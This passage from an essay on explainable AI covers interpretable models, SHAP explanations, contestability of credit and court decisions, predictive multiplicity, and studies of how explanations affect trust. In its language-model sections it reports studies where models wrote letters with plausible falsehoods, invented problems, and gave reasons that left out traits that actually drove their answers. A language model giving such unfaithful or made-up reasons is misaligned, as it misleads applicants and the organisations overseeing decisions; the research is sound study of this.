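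A readable model can also reveal a fault that affects many people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been giving these patients more intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Anyone reading the model could see the mistake, and the hospital could remove it, whereas a letter explaining the decision to one patient would probably not have exposed it.

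The usual objection to simple models is that complex ones are more accurate, and that post-hoc methods let an organisation use them and still give reasons. The OECD's commentary on its transparency principle raises the same concern. Rudin replied that simple models are often about as accurate for data with meaningful columns, such as credit files. Rudin and colleagues (2024) added in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that where many models are equally accurate, some are likely to be simple. The argument is weaker for images or free text, because a short table of points can make little use of raw pixels or words.

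A bank can settle the question for its own data by building both kinds of model and testing them on past borrowers. Suppose it decides 50,000 applications a year, and the complex model gets 4.8 per cent of them wrong and the readable one 5 per cent. The readable model would then make 100 more mistakes a year. It would still be the safer choice if, because it is easier to check, staff and applicants corrected over 100 more mistakes than they would with the complex one. If the two were equally accurate, applicants would probably gain nothing from the complex one.

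The results on informative explanations support Rudin, since explanations are most reliable for models that are already simple. But a model described as readable may not be simple enough for its explanations to be reliable. Additive models, in which each item of data contributes separately to the score, are a standard example of readable models, yet SHAP values are uninformative even for these if each item's contribution can be arbitrarily complicated.

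### When a language model writes the letter

An applicant can do little with a SHAP value of +0.135, so developers have begun to use large language models to turn such figures into letters. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how faithful these letters are. They trained models on four public datasets covering credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people with unfavourable results from each dataset. They then gave five language models each person's data and three most important SHAP values, and had each model write an explanation in plain English.

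Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate at reporting whether a factor had counted for or against the person, with 98.6 per cent correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 94.4 per cent and GPT-4o mini with 71.2 per cent. With three factors to a letter, even the best result means about four such errors in every hundred letters.

Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, which date from the 1970s, having no current account counted in an applicant's favour. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini always presented it as a reason for refusal. In other cases, the top three factors all favoured the person, and some models made up a problem, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. Such a letter is worse than a vague one because it gives the student something false to dispute or try to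 fix.

The errors were more common for some groups than for others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model described the most important factor correctly for only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men. Telling the model that a young employee was older made no real difference, which suggests that it was reacting to experience rather than age. The two most faithful models showed no such gaps between groups.

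Better models did not solve every problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of rejected law school applicants, it told 38 per cent of the non-white applicants and 12 per cent of the white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but it took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15 per cent of the less important factors when the model knew their race, and 28 per cent when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to students labelled as boys than to the same students labelled as girls. Withholding race, sex and similar traits removed most of these differences, but not the plausible falsehoods.

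None of the five models is among the strongest available now, and newer ones may well do better, but an organisation that sends thousands of letters has a reason to use a cheap one. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked the letters by having another language model extract the claims from each one, then comparing those claims with the SHAP values. In a manual check of 100 letters, the extraction was fully correct in 94. A bank could run the same comparison before sending its letters, but it would only learn whether each letter matched the SHAP values, which can also mislead.

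### When a language model makes the decision

If the language model itself decides who gets the loan, there may be no separate list of factors to check its reasons against. The model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with what drove its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with questions designed to trigger stereotypes. Models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the trait that had influenced them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the reasoning they wrote out first. The degree of dependence varied by task and was often lower in larger models.

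Those results are three years old and provide little evidence of how often today's models give unfaithful reasons. But an organisation can run a similar test on whatever model it uses. It could submit 1,000 loan files twice, changing only the applicant's name. If 30 decisions change and none of the stated reasons mentions the name, those reasons have left out something that mattered. The test can expose unfaithful reasons, but it cannot prove that the remaining ones are faithful.

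A model will also explain decisions it did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models short descriptions of people, along with a decision about hiring, medical care, credit or a legal risk rating, and asked only for the reasons, which the models supplied. A bank that asked a chatbot to explain a refusal, without giving it the score or the factors behind the decision, would get similar guesswork.

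Veldanda mainly examined whether the explanations changed with the person's name or description. Their length differed by a median of 13.5 words, and the differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. Veldanda found significant disparities on every measure, but this is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it sounds. The test counts any difference in either direction, and two names from the same group would probably have produced some differences too. The comparison by Van den Bulck and colleagues is stronger evidence because it tests for differences that consistently favour one group.

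### What the law needs from these methods

European law requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and a plausible but false explanation clearly fails that standard. It is harder to say which methods meet it. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived the properties an explanation needs from European and, in part, German rules. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) does something similar for the AI Act and ranks methods by their potential for compliance. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) have since published a systematic review of what they call the "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI stands for explainable AI).

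Part of the gap is that lawyers and engineers often want different things from an explanation. From a Shapley value of −45, the applicant can learn how much her debt share counted, but not whether the bank was entitled to count it or whether people with that much debt default more often. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that legal rights to an explanation rely too heavily on the technical methods, and that the law should focus more on whether a decision can be justified.

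Researchers have not agreed on what explainability means. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, surveyed papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Because explainability has no formal definition, the survey could identify relevant papers only by whether they claimed to be about it. For now, a court deciding whether a bank's explanation is good enough will get little help from a technical standard. An explanation that satisfies the court can still be of little use to an applicant who wants to contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) finds that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are all of limited value for this purpose.

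## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Many people who ask for explanations hope to catch mistakes with them. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how this is supposed to work. The explanation describes the model's rule, and a person compares that rule with what she already knows about the world. For example, the developers of LIME applied it to a model trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. A person can recognize this mistake without using statistics because she already knows that snow is not part of a wolf.

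Selbst and Barocas think common sense works well for judging rules that are obviously right or wrong, but many rules are merely strange. If a hospital's model linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, a doctor could not easily tell whether the link was an accident of the data or a real discovery. People also invent reasons too easily. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, and it is easy to imagine that such people show more initiative, even if they don't. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and concluded that the story would have convinced them equally well with the animals swapped.

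An applicant turned down by a bank faces a further difficulty, because she may be right that a rule is absurd even if the bank was right to refuse her.

### What can be wrong with a decision?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* expresses this difficulty in a set of definitions. A bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan. Let *y* be 1 if she would and 0 if she wouldn't. The bank cannot observe *y* in advance, so it relies on a probability instead. Let *p(x)* be the true share of people with data *x* who repay. The data warrant a loan if *p(x)* is above a cut-off τ, which reflects how much risk the bank accepts.

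A decision can match the data and still misjudge the person. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, 85 of them would repay, and a bank lends only if the probability of repayment is above 90 per cent. Under that rule, the data justify refusing all 100, but the bank misjudges the 85 who would have repaid.

The bank does not know *p(x)* either. It has a model's estimate, based on whatever figures are in its file. Both the estimate and the figures can be wrong, which gives the bank two more ways to go astray. Freiesleben, Meding and König arrange the possible errors in four levels, with the strongest grounds for a reversal at the top:

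| What is wrong | Their name for it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses someone who would have repaid | Normative contestability | Facts the model never saw |
| The bank refuses someone whose true data warrant a loan | Epistemic contestability | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The bank would decide wrongly about someone with similar data | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with sound common sense |
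| The model's estimate is off for someone with similar data | Somewhere inaccuracy | A LIME explanation that conflicts with sound common sense |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant herself. Nearly every model makes mistakes about somebody with data similar to hers, so proof of such a mistake gives the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

All four levels take the bank's aims and its cut-off as given. This is a practical choice, because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles. Someone who thinks 90 per cent is too strict, or that the bank should not consider her postcode, has an ethical complaint that these definitions leave out.

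### What counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can establish

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the old German credit data and looked for odd explanations. One refused applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344. According to the counterfactual explanation, she would have been approved if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. These results defy common sense, because two nearly identical applications should get the same answer and borrowing more should not make anyone a better risk.

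Something is clearly wrong here, but it could be either decision. Perhaps the tree should have approved the loan of 1,344, or perhaps it should have refused the loan of 1,382 as well. (It was also a poor model, correct for 68 per cent of applicants in data where 70 per cent were good risks. Approving everybody would have done slightly better.)

The theorem on counterfactuals generalises this. If two similar people ought to get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them, but not necessarily the one who complains. Suppose each applicant's data consist of one number *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability of repaying is also *x*, and the bank should lend to anyone at 0.5 or above. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* for anyone below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 40 per cent, and the bank refuses her. At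 0.26 the estimate would have been 52 per cent, and she would have got the loan. She has found a real inconsistency, but her own chance of repaying is 20 per cent, so the refusal was correct and the mistake is the approval at 0.26.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose that more income should always help, but LIME gives income a negative weight. If the average squared error of LIME's simple formula, measured against the model, is smaller than the variation that income produces in the formula, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. Otherwise, the negative weight may come from the formula's poor fit. Even if the estimates are wrong, every decision nearby may still be right. A model that estimates 90 per cent for someone whose true chance is 55 per cent is badly wrong, but with a cut-off of 50 per cent it still correctly approves that person.

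An anchor, a rule that holds in all or nearly all nearby cases, can also conflict with common sense. In the paper's example, a small decision tree refused all 83 past applicants who wanted a loan for more than 31 months and had a certain kind of checking-account record. Common sense might suggest that anyone with enough savings should get such a loan. Ten of the 83 had enough savings, so if the common-sense rule is correct, the tree was wrong to refuse them.

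The theorem shows only that there is a mistake somewhere near the applicant, which seems too weak a conclusion in one case. If she is among the ten, and the rule about savings has no exceptions, then her refusal was wrong. But this follows from the rule, which she could have relied on without seeing the anchor. Rules with no exceptions are hard to find. For example, many people would say that a very high salary is enough for a loan, until they hear about the applicant's debts.

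### A faithful reason for a wrong refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, disagreement among equally good models, and facts the model was not given. Wrong data is the simplest. The invented bank confused the applicant with someone of the same name and recorded her debt share as 40 per cent instead of 20. With the correct figure, she would have scored 410 and got the loan.

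Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her debts counted heavily against her. This explanation is faithful, since the figure of 40 per cent did cost her 120 points, and checking it against the model would only confirm it. She knows that she has some debt, so she may well conclude that her debt of 20 per cent is too much and start paying it off.

She can reliably discover the mistake only if she sees the recorded figure. A counterfactual might happen to reveal it, depending on how the bank phrases it. If the bank tells her that a debt share of 23 per cent would have been low enough, she will notice that hers, at 20 per cent, is already lower. If it tells her that her debt share needed to be 17 points lower, she will probably subtract 17 from 20 and try to get down to 3 per cent.

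Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an outdated or miscalculated debt ratio. They point out that clerical errors are more or less random, so nobody can design a counterfactual that will reliably expose them. It is easier and better to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

An error in the file justifies a reversal only if correcting it changes the result. If the applicant's true debt share had been 30 per cent, she would have scored 380 and the bank would still have refused her. She needs a way to find out what score the model would give her with the correct figure. If that score would have earned her the loan, the refusal is hard to defend, because the bank would have to doubt a model that it uses on everyone else.

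### When equally good models disagree

Even with perfect data, the applicant's result may depend on which model the bank built. Two models can each get 5 per cent of cases wrong, but a different 5 per cent. The difference can come from choices that have nothing to do with credit, such as the random number used to start training. Researchers call this disagreement about individuals predictive multiplicity. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), many equally accurate models commonly exist wherever outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending.

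Suppose the bank's procedure could have produced any of 100 equally good models, and that 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Her data warrant either a refusal or a loan. If they warrant a refusal, the 30 approving models are wrong about her. If they warrant a loan, the 70 refusing models are wrong. At least 30 of the 100 are wrong whichever it is, and this is the theorem:

P(the chosen model misjudges her) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

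The 30 per cent is how often the bank's procedure would produce a model that errs about this applicant. Her data are held fixed, while the choices the bank might have made in building the model vary. The figure is easily mistaken for the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse her. If her data warrant a refusal, the model that refused her was right, and the 30 per cent are all models the bank did not use. Calculating the probability that this refusal was wrong also requires knowing how likely it was, before taking the model's decision into account, that her data warranted a loan.

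She can fairly say that the bank's procedure does not settle her case, since it could easily have given the opposite answer. That is a good reason for a person to look at her file. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which is about medicine, recommends that software hold back such unstable cases for human review. It also mentions an objection from Creel and Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. Their argument seems right for a borrower who can try another bank, but it is less convincing for a welfare claimant, who has no other office to go to.

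Agreement among the models does not prove that a decision is correct either. The theorem assumes that the data are correct, so if all 100 models receive the namesake's debt, all 100 may refuse, and the bound is zero. Small samples also make disagreement look rarer than it is. If the possible models divide evenly and the bank trains only two, they will agree half the time, so the average estimate will be 25 per cent instead of 50.

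The result also depends on who builds the models and how. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the minority share the "conflict ratio" and tests ways of estimating it on artificial data in which half the people were impossible to classify. Training 10,000 models on the same sample missed much of the disagreement, because the models behaved alike. Training 200 models on randomly redrawn versions of the sample came much closer to the truth. A bank that wanted to report little disagreement could choose the first method.

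A bank could also object that researchers overstate the disagreement between models. In a test on American employment data, the best model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, and Frohnapfel and colleagues counted any model within ten percentage points of it as comparable. Few lenders would consider a model with 68 per cent accuracy as good as one with 78 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only models that the bank's own selection procedure could have produced. They want the bank to draw these models at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

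Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting conflict ratios would help developers comply with the EU AI Act, which requires them to document a system's accuracy for "specific persons". But the same provisions also mention groups of persons, so a developer could argue that group figures are enough. Either way, the information would go to authorities and the organisation using the system. A bank could use it to decide which refusals to check, but the applicant might not learn that the models had disagreed about her.

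If an employee makes the final decision, it is unclear how much the choice of model matters. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), on selective college admissions, notes that earlier research has generally not tested whether disagreement between models affects the decisions people make.

### Facts the model never saw

When software flags a student's essay for cheating, she may have handwritten notes and a version history that show the essay taking shape over three weeks. This evidence is a reason to drop the accusation, even though it reveals no fault in the flag, which may have been reasonable given the text alone. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and justify it by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

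In the earlier example, 85 of the 100 applicants with identical files would repay. Suppose that 60 of the 100 have a permanent job contract, which the model does not use, and that 57 of those 60 would repay, a rate of 95 per cent, which is high enough for this bank to lend. Of the other 40, only 28 would repay. If the bank accepts the contract as evidence, it lends to the 60 and misjudges 31 people (the 3 who default and the 28 good borrowers it still refuses), instead of the 85 it misjudges by refusing everyone.

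Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of people misjudged. This holds for a cut-off of 50 per cent, but not for all others. A very cautious bank might use new evidence to refuse people it would otherwise have approved, turning away dozens of good borrowers to avoid a few defaults. The problem disappears if only refused applicants can add evidence, because the bank then reverses a decision only when the new probability of repayment is above its cut-off.

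In practice the bank seldom knows the probability. It has no statistics on applicants who send an employer's letter, and applicants will send whatever makes them look good. The applicant has to argue that the letter makes enough difference, and the two sides end up negotiating.

An explanation can help someone contesting a decision see which fact to bring. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates a man called Yaojun as high risk, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not have been rated high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him see which assumption to challenge, but he also has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected,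 which many patients would not.

### When the reason itself is forbidden

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a rejected candidate learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she doesn't need to show that she was the best candidate. The law generally forbids employers to decide on the basis of race, so the counterfactual alone gives her grounds to demand a review. This is consistent with the results of Freiesleben and colleagues, who set aside ethical grounds for contesting a decision.

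But one sentence is often not enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could have confirmed that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness caused the result and that it had little to do with the work.

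The candidate also has to receive the right counterfactual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change may report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, even if the program counts it as a bigger change.

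Checking every forbidden trait soon requires many tests, because traits can matter in combination. A black woman might learn that she would still have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but would have succeeded as a white man. Even if each trait has only one alternative value, three traits give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote therefore propose that the person who got the decision should choose the counterfactuals. That person could submit a limited number of changes to their own data and see what the model would have decided. Kenji could change his race, and the loan applicant could enter a debt share of 20 per cent and see that she would have got the loan. The organisation could then no longer pick the least troublesome explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal, which they call "what-if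 access".

The limit exists because answers leak information. The invented bank's formula has only four numbers, the starting 300 and the three weights, so anyone who could see the scores of four well-chosen applicants could work it out. A complicated model would take many more questions, especially if the answers were only yes or no, but a company could still lose its trade secrets. Outsiders might also infer private facts about the people in its training data. Applicants who understood the model could game it, and Huang and Grote worry that this would mostly benefit people who are already privileged.

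A person who can ask only five questions, say, has to choose them well. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life well but not which parts of it are relevant. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could help her, as a doctor helps the patient. This would cost much more than sending an automatic letter, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

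Selbst and Barocas also warn that someone who moves a few sliders in an interactive tool will tend to infer a simple rule from the results, and that for a complex model the rule will probably be wrong. They fear that such tools could do more to placate people than to inform them. The danger is smaller for an applicant who enters her own correct figures, because she does not have to generalise from the answer, though she still needs a bank statement to prove that the figures are hers.

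### Is a counterfactual enough?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual may be enough of an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that explanations are mainly for contesting decisions, if a counterfactual can usually show only that the model is wrong about somebody, and not that it is wrong about the person contesting the decision.

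The court did treat checking one's data as a separate right. An applicant who uses both rights can learn that the file says 40 per cent and that 23 per cent would have been enough, and she can win with those two facts. But she has to know to ask for the file as well. She could not learn from either fact that 30 of 100 equally good models would have approved her.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives her rights to the rest. They read her right to express her point of view as a right to submit new evidence, and the right to an explanation as broad enough to cover what-if access and disagreement between models. The argument about new evidence is persuasive, since it is hard to see what other purpose expressing a point of view would serve. The argument about disagreement between models looks weaker after the German SCHUFA judgments, which left a scoring model's scientific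 soundness outside the right of access. Germany's new duty to disclose how informative a particular score is may be a better basis for that argument.

Defenders of counterfactual explanations have claimed from the start that such explanations help people contest decisions, which Wachter and colleagues listed as one of three purposes in the original proposal. Selbst and Barocas were unconvinced because the proposal's only example of a successful challenge involved inaccurate or missing data. They also noted that Wachter and colleagues conceded that a person would probably need to understand the model's logic to contest anything else.

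The best reply is that a counterfactual only has to start an inquiry, which is all that contestability requires on Huang and Grote's definition. Even if it doesn't prove that a particular refusal was wrong, it can help a bank decide which files to reopen. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that the explanation conflicts with common sense in 40 of those 50 and in 160 of the other 950. A reviewer who reopened those 200 files would find a mistake in one out of five, compared with one in twenty if she picked files at random.

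This works only if suspicious explanations are more common among wrong decisions. If nine out of ten refusals had one, whether right or wrong, the reviewer would reopen 900 files and find a mistake in only one out of twenty. The theorems do not establish which of these cases is closer to real lending. A bank could find out by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of its refusals and counting how many of the wrong ones had a suspicious explanation.

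## Do explanations make people more likely to question a decision?

People disagree about whether an explanation encourages an appeal. In the workshops that *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) describes, one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another thought an explanation might show someone that she had no reason to appeal. Later experiments have found more evidence for the second effect. People who get an explanation tend to trust the decision more and may be less inclined to challenge it.

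An explanation may make people feel informed, teach them how the system works, help them notice that a decision is wrong, or get them to act. Many studies measure only whether people feel informed, which does not reliably lead to the other three.

### An unfavourable ruling from an AI-assisted court

The most direct evidence on appeals comes from researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

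ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026) gives average answers on seven-point scales. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation, so people who got an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The release does not report how widely the answers varied. If their standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which is common on such scales, the intention to appeal fell by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect.

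Participants seem to have responded mostly to being treated well. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Participants could hardly have judged whether their own ruling was right from the general account of how the AI worked, yet it lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the specific account, which lowered it by 0.93 points.

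The release does not specify whether the imagined rulings were correct, which matters because fewer appeals are an improvement only if people give up the hopeless ones. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 per cent of them appeal, including 60 of the 100 with wrong rulings. An explanation that reassures everybody equally might cut the rate to 45 per cent. The court would then hear 450 appeals instead of 600, but 15 more wrong rulings would go unchallenged. A more informative explanation might lead 70 of the 100 people with wrong rulings to appeal, and only 270 of the other 900. The court would then hear only 340 appeals, but would review 10 more wrong rulings than it would without explanations.

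A court that counted only appeals would judge both explanations successful. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some participants a correct ruling and others a wrong one, then compare how many in each group wanted to appeal.

### Feeling fairly treated

Psychologists knew long before AI that people accept a bad result more readily if the procedure seemed fair. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling than those who experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among people who mainly blamed outside causes for the outcome of their case.

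Explanations can also make a machine's procedure seem fairer. In two experiments reported in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ordinary people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave litigants a hearing or made decisions that were easier to interpret.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of an explanation from those of a right to appeal. They told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused, using 24 versions of the story. In some versions, the bank explained how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got Kim the loan. In some, an employee checked the cases in which the software had low confidence. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the refusal, could contest it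 with new information, or could ask a different person to decide again.

The explanation made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and the right to contest did the same for their ratings of the procedure. With other factors set aside, the explanation accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the information ratings, and the right to contest accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the procedure ratings. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. Participants' judgements of how fair the bank had been overall depended more on the procedure than on the information.

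Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that a right to appeal seems more valuable to people who also know the reasons for the decision. Participants also doubted that the right to contest gave Kim much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without any right to contest, −0.81 with a chance to add information and −0.65 with a new human decision.

People with nothing at stake gave these fairness ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether Kim would have spotted a mistake. There is some evidence that explanations can also prompt criticism. Schoeffer and colleagues, in earlier work that Yurrita and colleagues cite, found that fuller explanations improved people's opinion of the information but led them to question how the bank used the factors.

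### Reasons with nothing in them

Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of an explanation, or merely to getting one, by giving some of them an explanation without any content. In the classic experiment, by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was for five pages, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent with a real reason, and 93 per cent with the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) suggests that empty reasons work because people aren't paying attention, and that people are more attentive when more is at stake.

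The same effect can occur with software. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with such "placebic" explanations. In one, an empty explanation raised trust in a recommendation as much as a real one did, and in another it made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. But in two of the experiments, empty explanations reassured people only when they seemed to come from a human rather than a machine.

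A refused mortgage is more like the twenty-page request than the five-page one, so an applicant may well notice that a sentence such as "your application did not meet our criteria" explains nothing. An empty explanation full of figures will be harder to recognise. The Dublin study compared two real explanations with no explanation, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall in the intention to appeal was due to the content of the explanations.

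### What do people want to know when they are accused?

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each saw a letter from their own city accusing them of doing so illegally and mentioning a fine of up to €21,750. The case came from a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to prioritise reports of illegal letting.

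All 21 people most wanted to know why the system had picked them. They then saw a feature attribution, the kind of list that SHAP produces, in which the street code had added 3.87 to the risk and an anonymous report had added 2.5. The list did not help. One person said, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to know what rule they had broken.

In the earlier loan study, by contrast, a preliminary survey asked 58 people which explanations would best help someone contest a refusal. The most common choice, at 29 per cent, was a feature attribution combined with a counterfactual explanation. The survey asked people to choose among five kinds of explanation, whereas the interviewees could say that what they had been given was useless. An income figure is also easier to dispute than a street code.

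The accused homeowners wanted something closer to a justification, which connects the facts of the case to a rule. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that justifications affect whether people intend to accept or contest a decision. Some interviewees said they would accept a first warning if the city gave good reasons for it, because they might not have known the rules. But an innocent owner who learns that the city has no record of her permit knows what to send to contest the decision.

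Few participants thought of challenging the system itself. Some did when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, since it is hard to prove that something did not happen. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked because they would not have known how to use the information. Those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to question the weights and how the city had developed the model.

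### Do explanations help professionals reject wrong advice?

A doctor or judge can usually overrule advice from software. She can make a mistake by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice, and a useful explanation should make both mistakes less likely.

An experiment with dermatologists shows why researchers need to count rejections of wrong advice separately from rejections of right advice. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, there were 569 cases in which the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 487 of them, or 86 per cent. In another 1,384 cases, the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and the doctors switched in only 139, or 10 per cent. They mostly ignored the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the 86 per cent is not evidence that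 they were good at catching errors. Overall, they corrected 139 answers and gave up 82 right ones, a net gain of 57.

Explanations have not solved this problem. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants were right 63 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Showing participants how each factor contributed to a prediction did not help them judge when to trust it, and if anything made their final answers slightly less accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

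Recent reviews are a little more favourable, mainly for medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, of which 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one study that varied whether the advice was right, clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But three of the 11 also found signs of over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or the clinician was short of time. Both conditions are common in a busy hospital or welfare office.

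*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that whether the AI was correct and what the clinician already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explainability. Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse. Only five of the studies it reviewed measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so when an explanation fails, researchers often can't tell whether the clinician disbelieved it, misunderstood it or believed it too readily. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user studies outside medicine that also had inconsistent results. In one of them, people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence.

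Judges had a different problem with counterfactual explanations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes American judges thinking aloud while using a risk score to decide whether to release defendants before trial. At first they mistook the counterfactuals for facts about the defendant. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them. The sample was tiny, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but their objection is sensible.

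Experience may not correct mistaken trust either. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. They were not told whether the system had been tested and probably assumed it had.

### Which explanations improve what?

Almost any explanation can make people feel informed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised both people's sense that they understood an AI's decisions and their trust. Because such explanations can be fluent but false, this finding is as much a reason for caution as a reason to use them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but this doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

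Explanations need some content to produce real understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes chess puzzles in which people who got explanations they could act on did significantly better in tests than people who got empty ones. Tests like this are much better evidence of understanding than people's own ratings, because someone who has learned nothing can still tick "I understand".

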